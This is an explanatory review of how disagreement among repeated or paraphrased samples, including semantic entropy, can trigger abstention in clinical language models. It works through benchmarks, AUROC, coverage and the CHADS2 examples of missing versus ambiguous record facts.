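# Sampling and paraphrase disagreement as a signal for abstention in clinical language models

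## How a model's doubt is measured and used to withhold an answer

A clinical language model is a large language model (a program that produces text one word or word-piece at a time) used on medical material. It may be a general commercial system or a smaller one that its developers trained further on medical text. Such models tend to give a fluent answer whether or not the material they are given supports one, so researchers have looked for a warning sign that software can compute. One candidate is disagreement between answers. The system runs the same question several times, or in several wordings, and withholds its answer if the results vary widely. It is less settled whether this variation is related to gaps in the patient's record.

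### What the model reads and returns

The input may be a doctor's note, an extract from a hospital record (laboratory values, a medication list, past diagnoses) or a message from a patient. The output may be a diagnosis, a dose, a paragraph of advice or, in most experiments, the letter of an answer to a multiple-choice exam question. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to clinical practice. Its data were 24,367 notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, covering 12 diseases and averaging 1,640 words each. For each note, the model had to name the disease, explain the diagnosis from the findings, judge whether the note lacked the evidence for a definite diagnosis, and explain that judgement.

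The model has only that text, whereas a clinician who finds no kidney function in a note can open another system, phone the laboratory or ask the patient. Such gaps are common. In *Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (2005), 253 clinicians in 32 primary care clinics completed questionnaires on 1,614 visits and reported that important clinical information was missing at 13.6% of them. Laboratory results were missing most often (6.1% of all visits). The clinicians thought that 44% of the gaps were at least somewhat likely to adversely affect the patient. The data are from 2003, and clinicians with full electronic records reported fewer gaps (odds ratio 0.40), so the rate today may well be lower, but clinicians could report only the gaps they noticed.

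### Why the same question can bring different answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every word-piece, or token, in its vocabulary. The software then either takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the random draw departs from the greedy choice. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one.

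Suppose the model has to name an anticoagulant and gives apixaban a probability of 0.6, warfarin 0.3 and heparin 0.1. At temperature 1, ten runs will name apixaban about six times, warfarin three times and heparin once. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities sharpen to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they flatten to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of apixaban approaches 1. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so an early difference can lead two runs to follow different reasoning.

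All ten runs use the same patient and prompt. Only the random sampling differs, so the spread of answers roughly reflects the probabilities the model computed for that prompt. A missing laboratory value will scatter the answers if it flattens those probabilities, but not if the model answers as though the value were typical.

### Abstention and the scores that trigger it

Abstention means that the system withholds an answer, and it can take several forms. Suppose a user asks for the dose of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear, but the patient's note omits kidney function. The system can decline to give a dose, ask for the latest creatinine result, or refer the case to a pharmacist or physician. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued in *Second opinion needed* that medical models need some way to return "I don't know", because a clinic can then bring in human expertise or collect more data.

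Whether the model should ask a question or hand the case to a person depends on why it is uncertain. Asking helps when a fact is missing from the record and somebody can supply it, or when the record is ambiguous and somebody can clarify it. If the model has every fact but lacks the medical knowledge to use them, asking doesn't help, and the case should go to a person. A signal that doesn't distinguish these causes can still justify abstaining, but it can't be used to choose the next step.

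To abstain automatically, the system needs a confidence score: a number that it can compare with a cut-off. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, sort the sources of such scores into four families:

- Token probabilities: the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its own answer, which software can average or multiply together.
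- Stated confidence: a figure or phrase ("90% sure") that the model writes when the prompt requests one.
- Agreement among samples: how far several answers to the same or similar prompts coincide in meaning.
- Internal activations: the numbers inside the network while it processes the prompt, on which researchers can train a small classifier to predict doubt.

Token probabilities and activations require access to the model's internals, which the companies behind closed commercial models often do not give. Stated confidence needs only the model's text output, but it is unreliable. The survey reports that the stated figures mostly fall between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, and that even large models remain overconfident. Measuring agreement among samples also needs only text, though it requires running the model several times. Needing only text explains much of the method's appeal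 for clinical use, where a hospital may be renting a model whose internals it cannot access.

### Judging a score: AUROC, coverage and selective risk

The table below ranks ten invented questions from least doubt to most. Each has a doubt score between 0 and 1, which could come from any of the four families. The last two columns of each row give the result if the system answers that question and all those above it, and abstains on the rest.

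| Question | Doubt score | Answer | Record | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | right | complete | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.05 | right | complete | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.08 | right | incomplete | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.12 | wrong | incomplete | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.20 | right | complete | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.31 | right | complete | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.44 | wrong | incomplete | 70% | 29% |
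| 8 | 0.58 | right | incomplete | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.73 | wrong | complete | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | wrong | complete | 100% | 40% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers all ten questions here gets four wrong, so its selective risk is 40%. With a cut-off just below question 6, it answers six questions and gets one wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 17%. A stricter cut-off after question 3 removes the errors but leaves seven questions unanswered.

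The cut-off for abstaining depends on how heavily an abstention is penalized. Kompa and colleagues describe a scheme with a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and α, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. The expected penalty for answering is then the probability of being wrong, so the system should abstain whenever that probability exceeds α. This rule needs a calibrated score, one that matches how often answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% should be right.

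AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the cases, so it requires neither a cut-off nor calibrated scores. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. If the positives are wrong answers, the table has four of them (questions 4, 7, 9 and 10) and six right answers, which makes 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher doubt score in 20 of those pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, and the score is good at identifying wrong answers. If the positives are instead incomplete records (questions 3, 4, 7 and 8), there are again 24 pairs, but the incomplete record has the higher score in only 12 of them. The AUROC is then 0.50, which means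 the score is no better than chance at identifying incomplete records.

The cases behind the second figure are ordinary. In questions 9 and 10 the record holds everything necessary and the model gets the medicine wrong, so a request for more data would waste a clinician's time. In question 4 a fact is missing, and the model gives a wrong answer with hardly any doubt. In question 3 a fact is missing but the answer is right, either by luck or because that fact could not have changed it. With the cut-off after question 6, a system that treated high doubt as a sign of a missing fact would ask for more data four times. Two of those requests would be pointless, and the system would miss two of the four incomplete records.

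Most published AUROCs for medical questions measure how well disagreement predicts error. Examiners normally include every fact needed to answer a question, so experiments on unaltered examination questions cannot test whether disagreement also detects missing facts. The two are related because missing facts do cause errors, but only experiments that remove facts can measure how closely.

### Why the model's own decision to abstain is not enough

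*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., ACL 2026) found that models rarely abstain on their own when they should, which is a reason to use an outside score. Its benchmark, MedQAbstain, replaces the correct option in standard medical multiple-choice questions with "I abstain" and frames the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models rarely abstained, whatever the difficulty of the wrong options, and even when the question itself was hidden.

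Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, ran a very similar test on five commercial and open models between November 2025 and April 2026. They drew 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, deleted the correct option from half of them and shuffled the two halves together. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, but they still picked an option on 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the altered questions. On AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools, the range was 53% to 82%. A stricter prompt, which told the models they must abstain unless highly confident, lowered the average from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA,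 but lost more accuracy than the others.

These figures are limited as evidence about incomplete records, because deleting the correct option leaves the patient's information intact. The model has to detect that the list of options is defective, or, as *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes the desired behaviour in the same set-up, reject the option set. Detecting that a potassium result was never recorded is a different task. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests the two separately. One condition removes the answer and offers an option stating that none of the others is correct, and another removes the clinical context and offers an option stating that there is not enough information. In MedQAbstain, the hidden-question condition is the one relevant to missing facts, though it is extreme, since real records are rarely missing everything at once.

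Another part of the study by Handler and colleagues is a closer match. It used 181 health conversations that physicians had marked as low in risk and needing more context. Without the stricter prompt, the models answered without seeking clarification in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of these conversations. Where context was lacking but the situation looked urgent, the comparable failure, advice without suitable escalation, occurred in only 5% to 36% of cases. A language model graded the responses, which adds some noise, although a second model agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.685, where 1 is full agreement). Grading noise is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two categories. The models seem to become cautious when there are signs of danger, but mostly not when information is missing.

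Larger or more accurate models may not solve this. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general benchmark of unanswerable questions, found that scale and accuracy did not reliably improve abstention. When models abstained, they were usually right to do so, but they caught too few of the unanswerable questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found much the same about model size on medical questions. They also found that adding an explicit abstention option raised the models' measured uncertainty far more than altering the question did. If a model's uncertainty depends more on the answer format than on the content of the case, any outside score built from it may poorly reflect what is in the record.

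The main alternative is to train the model to flag insufficient evidence itself. On the hospital notes of Zhou and colleagues, half of which lacked the evidence for a definite diagnosis, the best model without this training scored 0.057 out of 1 at recognising such cases. Random guessing would score higher, so the models probably almost never raised the flag. After training on diagnostic criteria, the scores rose to between 0.594 and 0.658. The trained models averaged 0.471 on diseases that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Training works, at least in part, but unlike sampling the same prompt ten times, it needs thousands of annotated notes and a model whose weights the hospital can change.

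## Missing facts, ambiguous facts and answers that depend on neither

Zhou and colleagues trained their models to raise a single flag, for insufficient evidence, but the right response to the flag depends on what caused it. The table lists four causes and the remedy for each.

| Cause | What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A fact that bears on the question is absent from the record | No kidney function in a note about a drug that the kidneys clear | Obtain the fact |
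| Ambiguous fact | The record contains the fact in a form that allows more than one reading | "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis | Ask what the writer meant |
| Knowledge gap | The model lacks some medical knowledge or fails to apply it | A complete record, but an outdated dosing rule | Consult a source |
| Unsettled medicine | Guidelines give no directive | An extra vaccine dose in a group that nobody has studied | Say that evidence is lacking |

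These remedies do not substitute for one another, because a guideline will not contain a particular patient's creatinine and the patient cannot settle a question that no trial has answered. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that the user may not know the missing fact either. The system can then still explain how the answer depends on that fact, or refer the case.

A gap in a model's medical knowledge can also hide a missing fact. A model that has not learned that the kidneys clear a drug may not flag that the creatinine is missing. In a table of patient data, software can find an empty cell without any medical knowledge. Kirchhof and colleagues note that free text has no fixed list of columns and that there is no limit to the further context that might matter. Deciding that a fact is missing from a note therefore takes medical knowledge.

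### Knowledge gaps and unsettled medicine

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 short vignettes about Australian rules for drug subsidies, billing, professional obligations, triage and immunisation. Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the text of the governing rule in the prompt. Epstein compared the two answers, excluding questions where the comparison would be uninformative or the model had declined to answer unaided. The model gave at least one wrong answer in 791 of the remaining 3,398 comparisons. In 684 of those 791 (86%) it was wrong unaided and right with the rule, in 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right unaided and wrong with the rule.

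This supports consulting a source to fill a knowledge gap. Some of the supplied rules contain the answer word for word, but the share was still 81% on the other questions. The result is a best case because a working system would have to find the right rule itself. Many of the questions also concern billing and subsidies more than medicine. Ten of the models also answered with a web search in July 2026, and all ten improved, to between 84% and 95% accuracy.

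Five of the 142 questions concern points on which the guideline gives no directive. Epstein calls them equipoise items and pairs each with a settled question on the same topic. The right response is to say that the evidence is insufficient, and the prompt gave every model a way to abstain. The models gave a directive anyway in 115 of 140 answers (82%). In 23 of the other 25 cases, the model did commit to an answer on the paired settled question, so the correct abstentions were not just a habit of abstaining.

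Five questions, all on immunisation, are too few to show how models handle unsettled medicine in general. Epstein also wrote all the answer keys alone, nobody has independently reviewed them, and two have turned out to be wrong. Still, 82% is high enough that a few more wrong keys would probably not reverse the finding for these questions.

### One stroke score and three notes

Missing and ambiguous facts are both problems in the record, and the CHADS2 score can illustrate the difference. CHADS2 estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and 2 points for a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief episode with stroke-like symptoms. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Guidelines now use later scores, but CHADS2 is short enough to work through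 by hand.

| Note | What the record contains | Possible score | High risk? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aged 78, hypertension, nothing else | 2 to 6 | Yes | Answer |
| B | Aged 70, hypertension, no heart failure, no diabetes, no mention of stroke or TIA | 1 or 3 | Depends on the stroke history | Obtain the stroke history |
| C | As note B, plus the entry "?TIA 2019" | 1 or 3 | Depends on what the entry means | Ask what the writer meant |

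Note A lacks three of the five items, but age and hypertension already bring the score to 2, and the missing items cannot lower it. The question is therefore determinable, meaning that its answer stays the same whatever the missing facts turn out to be. Note B lacks only one item, but that item decides the answer, so a count of missing facts would wrongly rank Note B as more answerable than Note A.

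Notes B and C have the same possible scores but require different actions. For note B, someone has to ask the patient about a stroke or search older records for one. For note C, someone has to find out whether the writer of "?TIA 2019" suspected a TIA that nobody ever confirmed, or was sure of the TIA and unsure of the year. If it turns out that the writer only suspected a TIA, the ambiguity is resolved but the stroke history is still unknown, so note C becomes a case like note B. The same entry would be a harmless ambiguity in note A, because that patient is at high risk on either reading.

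### The general rule

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rule for any score with a threshold T, using two totals. S_min is the total if every unknown item takes its lowest possible value, and S_max is the total if every one takes its highest.

- If S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the criterion.
- If S_max < T, the patient does not meet it.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the record cannot settle the question.

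With T = 2, note A has an S_min of 2 and falls under the first line. Notes B and C both have an S_min of 1 and an S_max of 3, so they fall under the third. The rule treats an ambiguous item like a missing one, by allowing every value the item could take. A system can therefore use the rule to decide whether to answer, but not which question to ask if it abstains.

The same idea applies beyond scores. Suppose r is the recorded facts, u is the unknown ones and f(r, u) is the right answer given both. The question is determinable if f(r, u) is the same for every possible u. For a score, u is a short list of items with known ranges. For an open diagnosis, nobody can list every possible u, so a clinician has to judge whether some unrecorded finding could change the answer.

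Whether an answer can be determined depends on both the note and the question. Under CHA2DS2-VASc, one of the later scores, being aged 65 to 74 adds a point. The patient in note B then has at least 2 points, which meets the threshold Watanabe and colleagues use for this score in their prompts. The stroke history is still missing, but the answer no longer depends on it.

The rule also treats unlikely values the same as likely ones. A 70-year-old whose note does not mention a stroke has probably not had one, but note B is still undeterminable. Clinical practice is often looser. If a thorough cardiology letter lists the patient's past illnesses without mentioning a stroke, many readers would reasonably conclude that the patient has not had one.

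### How models handle incomplete scores

Watanabe and colleagues used the rule to build a benchmark of 188 invented cases around 16 scores, including CHADS2, CURB-65 for pneumonia and the Apgar score for newborns. They started from complete cases and removed facts step by step, which gave 64 complete cases, 60 incomplete but determinable cases and 64 undeterminable cases. One determinable case describes a 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and a past cerebral infarction (a type of stroke). The infarction alone adds 2 points to his CHADS2 score. If the case did not mention it, his score could be anything from 0 to 5.

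Eight models had to choose between "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". Each model first had to explain every score, and the researchers counted only the scores it explained correctly, 88% of them on average. They wanted to keep knowledge gaps from affecting the results. Removing this filter changed no model's overall accuracy by more than 0.02.

The table gives the share of correct answers with a prompt to think step by step. The last two columns come from a separate prompt with worked examples.

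| Model | Complete | Determinable | Undeterminable | Determinable, with examples | Undeterminable, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| o3-pro | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
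| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Without worked examples, the models made few mistakes on determinable cases and many on undeterminable ones, where they usually gave a definite answer. GPT-5.2 did worst, recognising 9% of the undeterminable cases with a plain prompt that asked only for the verdict. The models also abstained when the record was sufficient, less often but not rarely. Across all prompts without examples, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 on determinable cases and from 0.09 to 0.75 on undeterminable ones.

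With the step-by-step prompt, the models recognised 59% of the undeterminable cases for scores with up to five components, but only 32% for scores with more. Having each model check its own answers in a separate session, and keeping only those it judged correct, did not improve accuracy on undeterminable cases.

Watanabe and colleagues have only weak evidence that reducing premature judgments increases needless abstention, and too little to claim that it "inevitably" does. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt without examples, the rank correlation between accuracy on undeterminable cases and accuracy on determinable cases was −0.35 (p = 0.097), which is not statistically significant. The correlation was stronger, at −0.45 (p = 0.027), in the first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, which had half as many cases (94). A more cautious prompt, which told the models to abstain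 if unsure and warned that mistakes could send the user to prison, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on undeterminable cases from 0.60 to 0.68 compared with the plain prompt, while its accuracy on determinable cases stayed at 0.95. For Llama 4 Maverick, the same change did look like a trade-off, as accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75 on undeterminable cases and fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on determinable ones.

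A physician sorted 245 wrong answers from the step-by-step prompt by their reasoning. In 186 of them (76%), the error was imputation, meaning that the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item and answered as if the record contained it. In the first version the figure was 102 of 125 (82%). In note B, imputation would mean reading the absence of any mention of stroke as "no stroke" and answering that the risk is not high. In another 41 errors (17%), the model treated incompleteness itself as a reason to abstain or to choose the more severe verdict. Most of the remaining 18 were mistakes in adding up points or comparing the total with the threshold. The published accuracy tables imply about 275 errors under this prompt, so the classification may not cover all of them, but imputation would still account for the majority.

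Worked examples raised all eight models' accuracy on undeterminable cases, to between 0.88 and 0.98. Accuracy on determinable cases rose for four models and fell for two. The examples used CHA2DS2-VASc, which was not among the 16 scores, and the prompt stated the rule with S_min, S_max and the threshold. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models can follow this reasoning but do not come up with it on their own.

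Some of the apparent failure may instead reflect a different convention for reading notes. The prompts without examples didn't specify whether to treat an unmentioned finding as absent or unknown, whereas the worked examples included "not mentioned → 0 or 1". Convention probably doesn't explain all of the failure, since in some of the undeterminable cases the note contained almost no medical history. The distinction may matter little for safety, because a model that silently assumes "no stroke" is dangerous whatever the reason, but adding a sentence about the convention to the prompt would be easy to try.

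The benchmark has other limits. Every case is an invented vignette that describes each included item unambiguously, so the benchmark has many cases like note B and none like note C. One physician wrote and verified the cases and their correct answers. The eight models are older than the best ones in Epstein's study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered each case once per prompt, so the results cannot show whether its answers vary from run to run.

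### Why aleatoric and epistemic do not fit

Much of the literature divides uncertainty into two categories, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, as in the toss of a fair coin, and no further information can reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A knowledge gap is plainly epistemic, but researchers disagree about how to classify a gap in the record.

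*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ambiguous inputs as a source of irreducible, aleatoric uncertainty. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), which studies when to resolve ambiguity by asking a question, also classes ambiguous user intent as aleatoric. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the label to medical questions that omit essential details. They call this uncertainty irreducible, although they reduce it by asking the user for the details. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) instead classes uncertainty from missing data as epistemic, because more observations would remove it. The uncertainty caused by the stroke history missing from note B would therefore be aleatoric for Liu and colleagues but epistemic under this last definition.

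Liu and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as H(p(y | x)), where x is the text of the question, p(y | x) is the probability of each answer given that text, and H is entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads over several. Suppose that 15% of patients with a record like note B have had a stroke or TIA. Given only that note, the right answer is "high risk" with probability 0.15 and "not high risk" with probability 0.85, so the entropy is 0.61 bits. Even a perfect model cannot lower this number if it reads only the note, and in that sense the uncertainty is irreducible. But a phone call to the patient could lower it to zero by adding the missing history to x.

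Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point about conversations. At any fixed moment, the text so far leaves some uncertainty that the system cannot remove. That uncertainty becomes reducible if the system may ask another question, and whatever remains when it stops asking counts as irreducible again. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who concluded in an engineering paper that these labels only indicate which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

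The labels can do harm if a clinical system treats "aleatoric" as "nothing to be done". It would then group the entry "?TIA 2019", which a colleague may be able to explain in a minute, with a vaccine question that no one can yet answer. Of the four causes, unsettled medicine is the closest to a coin toss for the system, because asking the patient or the record-keeper won't help, although future research might.

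Measuring the two kinds separately has also proved difficult. Kirchhof and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments, using several estimation methods, in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. With correlations that high, computing both would add little information. They accept that the terms are still useful, for example in choosing training data, if authors define them.

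Classifying uncertainty by its remedy avoids much of this trouble. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two categories with three: input ambiguity, which calls for a clarifying question; knowledge gaps, which call for looking things up or more training data; and decoding randomness, which calls for different sampling settings. This is closer to what a clinic needs, but decoding randomness comes from the software, not from the patient or from medicine, and the scheme has no category for questions that medicine hasn't settled. It also has no separate category for missing facts, which would presumably count as input ambiguity.

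### When datasets call missing context ambiguity

Researchers also merge missing and ambiguous facts in the data they use to test uncertainty scores. To build the benchmark CV-MedBench, Liu and colleagues made clear examination questions "ambiguous" by leaving out clinical details, using vaguer words or adding mild contradictions, and gave all the results one label. Their opening example is a user who asks about taking ibuprofen for pain without mentioning any medical details. That question lacks facts, as note B does, but nothing in it has two meanings. Kirchhof and colleagues likewise treat missing input and sentences with several meanings as forms of what they call underspecification.

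A single label may be enough for a system that only has to decide whether to ask something. But it cannot show whether a score distinguishes missing facts from ambiguous ones, and it can hide a large difference in how well the score detects each. Suppose half of the altered questions lack a fact and the other half contain an ambiguous one. A score with an AUROC of 0.9 for missing facts and 0.5 for ambiguous ones would have the same overall AUROC, 0.7, as a score that reached 0.7 on both, even though the first would be better at detecting incomplete records.

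Another problem with benchmarks that remove context is that they often assume an incomplete question calls for abstention. Watanabe and colleagues criticize earlier work for this, including MedAbstain, in which Machcha and colleagues remove information from existing medical questions. A system that always abstained would be right on 64 of the 124 incomplete cases in ClinDet-Bench (52%), but it would score 100% if the answer key treated every incomplete case as undeterminable.

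Such a key would also make the evaluation of a disagreement score inaccurate. If ten samples all agree that the patient in note A is at high risk, the lack of disagreement is correct, but a test that counts every incomplete record as a positive case would record a miss.

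## Disagreement among repeated samples

Ten samples that all put the patient in note A at high risk are easy to interpret. When samples differ, a system needs a number for how widely they spread. It can compute one in four steps:

1. Fix the prompt, including the patient's record, and the decoding settings.
2. Run the model N times with random sampling.
3. Extract the final answer from each run and group equal answers together.
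4. Count the answers in each group and divide by N.

Suppose group j contains n_j of the N answers, so that its share is p_j = n_j / N. The majority share is the largest of these shares. Answer entropy combines all of them:

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits, the unit used earlier for note B.

If ten answers split 7 to 3, the majority share is 0.7 and the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats. If all ten agree, the majority share is 1 and the entropy is zero, because ln 1 = 0.

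| Split of ten answers | Majority share | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7–3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

Majority share and entropy can rank questions differently. A 5–5 split is more doubtful than a 7–1–1–1 split by majority share, but less doubtful by entropy. When only two answers are possible, both scores always give the same ranking.

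Ten runs give a rough estimate. If a model gives its main answer with a probability of 0.9, all ten runs will agree 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and the entropy will be zero. The 95% upper limit on the probability of any other answer is 26% after ten identical answers and 7% after 41.

Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. In the earlier example, a model gave apixaban, warfarin and heparin probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy of those probabilities is 0.90 nats at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.04 at temperature 2, so a cut-off chosen at one temperature won't carry over to another. The ranking of questions by entropy may be less sensitive to temperature. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) repeated their benchmark of clinical questions at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, and for most models this made little difference to how well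 entropy separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Step 3 is easy when the answer is an option letter, but two sentences can differ in every word and recommend the same thing. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models almost never repeated themselves word for word, even at a temperature of 0.2. Llama 3.1 8B produced a unique text on up to 99% of runs, but the similarity in meaning between runs was 0.94 to 0.97. A system that compared exact texts would find near-maximal disagreement on almost every question.

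Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping the answers by meaning and then computing the entropy over the groups, which they called semantic entropy. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be too. A small classifier labels a pair of answers, in each direction, as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The software only has to compare a new answer with one member of each existing group.

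In the original method, the probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities that the model assigned to the texts in it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in cluster c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the clusters

Here x is the prompt. These sums require token probabilities. A system with access only to the generated text can use the share of samples in each cluster instead, which makes the formula the same as the answer entropy above, but computed over clusters of meaning.

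Suppose a model is sampled ten times about a patient with chest pain and answers "myocardial infarction" five times, "heart attack" four times and "pericarditis" (inflammation of the sac around the heart) once. The first two terms name the same diagnosis.

| Entailment judgment | Clusters | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the first two terms match | 9–1 | 0.33 |
| Faulty: the first two terms differ | 5–4–1 | 0.94 |

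The faulty judgment nearly triples the entropy. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would then abstain even though nine of ten samples agree. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with the same proportions, in which "Paris" and "It's Paris" are two answers to a question about the capital of France.

They also checked the classifier by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of general questions and 95.5% on another. But if ten differently worded answers all mean the same thing, the software has to make nine correct comparisons to put them in one cluster. It would succeed only about half the time at 92.7% accuracy if errors were independent. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and many samples are close copies of each other. However, neither set of questions was medical, and a general classifier may not recognise clinical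 synonyms.

The correct grouping is sometimes unclear. "ST-elevation myocardial infarction" entails "myocardial infarction", but not the reverse, so two-way entailment puts them in different clusters. Separating them is reasonable if the question is about emergency treatment, which differs for the more specific diagnosis, but it exaggerates the disagreement if the question is whether the patient has had a heart attack.

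A language model can also do the grouping. *Calibrated?* (2026) used a prompt to cluster answers by clinical meaning, with instructions to group those that recommend the same drug or drug class and separate those that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Apixaban and rivaroxaban are different drugs in the same class, so both instructions apply. If the model groups them together, an even split between the two has an entropy of zero, which would be acceptable for a question about the type of treatment but not for one about a dose.

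The method used to match answers may not matter much when the answers are short. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) compared entailment with simple rules for matching free-text answers. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.692 with entailment and 0.686 with the rules.

### What the score estimates

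All these scores estimate the spread of one model's answers to one prompt at one set of decoding settings, not the spread of answers consistent with the record. Either spread can be larger than the other, as four invented results for the CHADS2 notes illustrate. Note A has enough information to establish that the patient is at high risk, but the risk level can't be determined from note B because it does not mention the stroke history.

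| Note | Verdicts the record allows | How the model behaves | Ten samples | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High risk | Always adds up correctly | 10–0 | 0 |
| A | High risk | Sometimes miscounts | 7–3 | 0.61 |
| B | High risk or not | Always assumes no stroke | 10–0 | 0 |
| B | High risk or not | Sometimes assumes a stroke | 7–3 | 0.61 |

Either entropy can occur with either note, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish the complete case from the incomplete one. Whether the two cases have different scores on average depends on how often models miscount and how often they impute.

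A model's samples could reproduce the uncertainty in the record, but the sampling procedure doesn't guarantee it. If 15% of patients with a record like note B have had a stroke or TIA, a model that reproduced this uncertainty would answer "high risk" in 15% of its samples, and the entropy would be 0.42 nats (0.61 bits). A model that always chose the more likely verdict would be right for 85% of these patients, with an entropy of zero.

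In their systematic review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that underspecified prompts, random decoding and ambiguous meaning all contribute to the variation in a model's output, and that the measured uncertainty usually reflects a mix of these sources.

### How well disagreement detects wrong clinical answers

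Researchers have mostly tested whether these scores predict errors. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the paper that introduced Google's medical model Med-PaLM. They used Flan-PaLM, the general model from which they built Med-PaLM, and sampled 41 answers with step-by-step reasoning to each MedQA question. They withheld the most common answer when too few samples agreed with it. At 55% coverage, accuracy reached 82.5%, a selective risk of 17.5%.

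Flan-PaLM's accuracy on all the questions was 67.6%, using a majority vote among 11 samples. If the 41-sample vote was about as accurate, then out of 100 questions the system would answer 55 and get 45 of them right. About 22 of the 45 answers it withheld would also have been right. About half of the withheld answers would therefore have been wrong, compared with less than a fifth of the answers it gave. Singhal and colleagues called their analysis preliminary.

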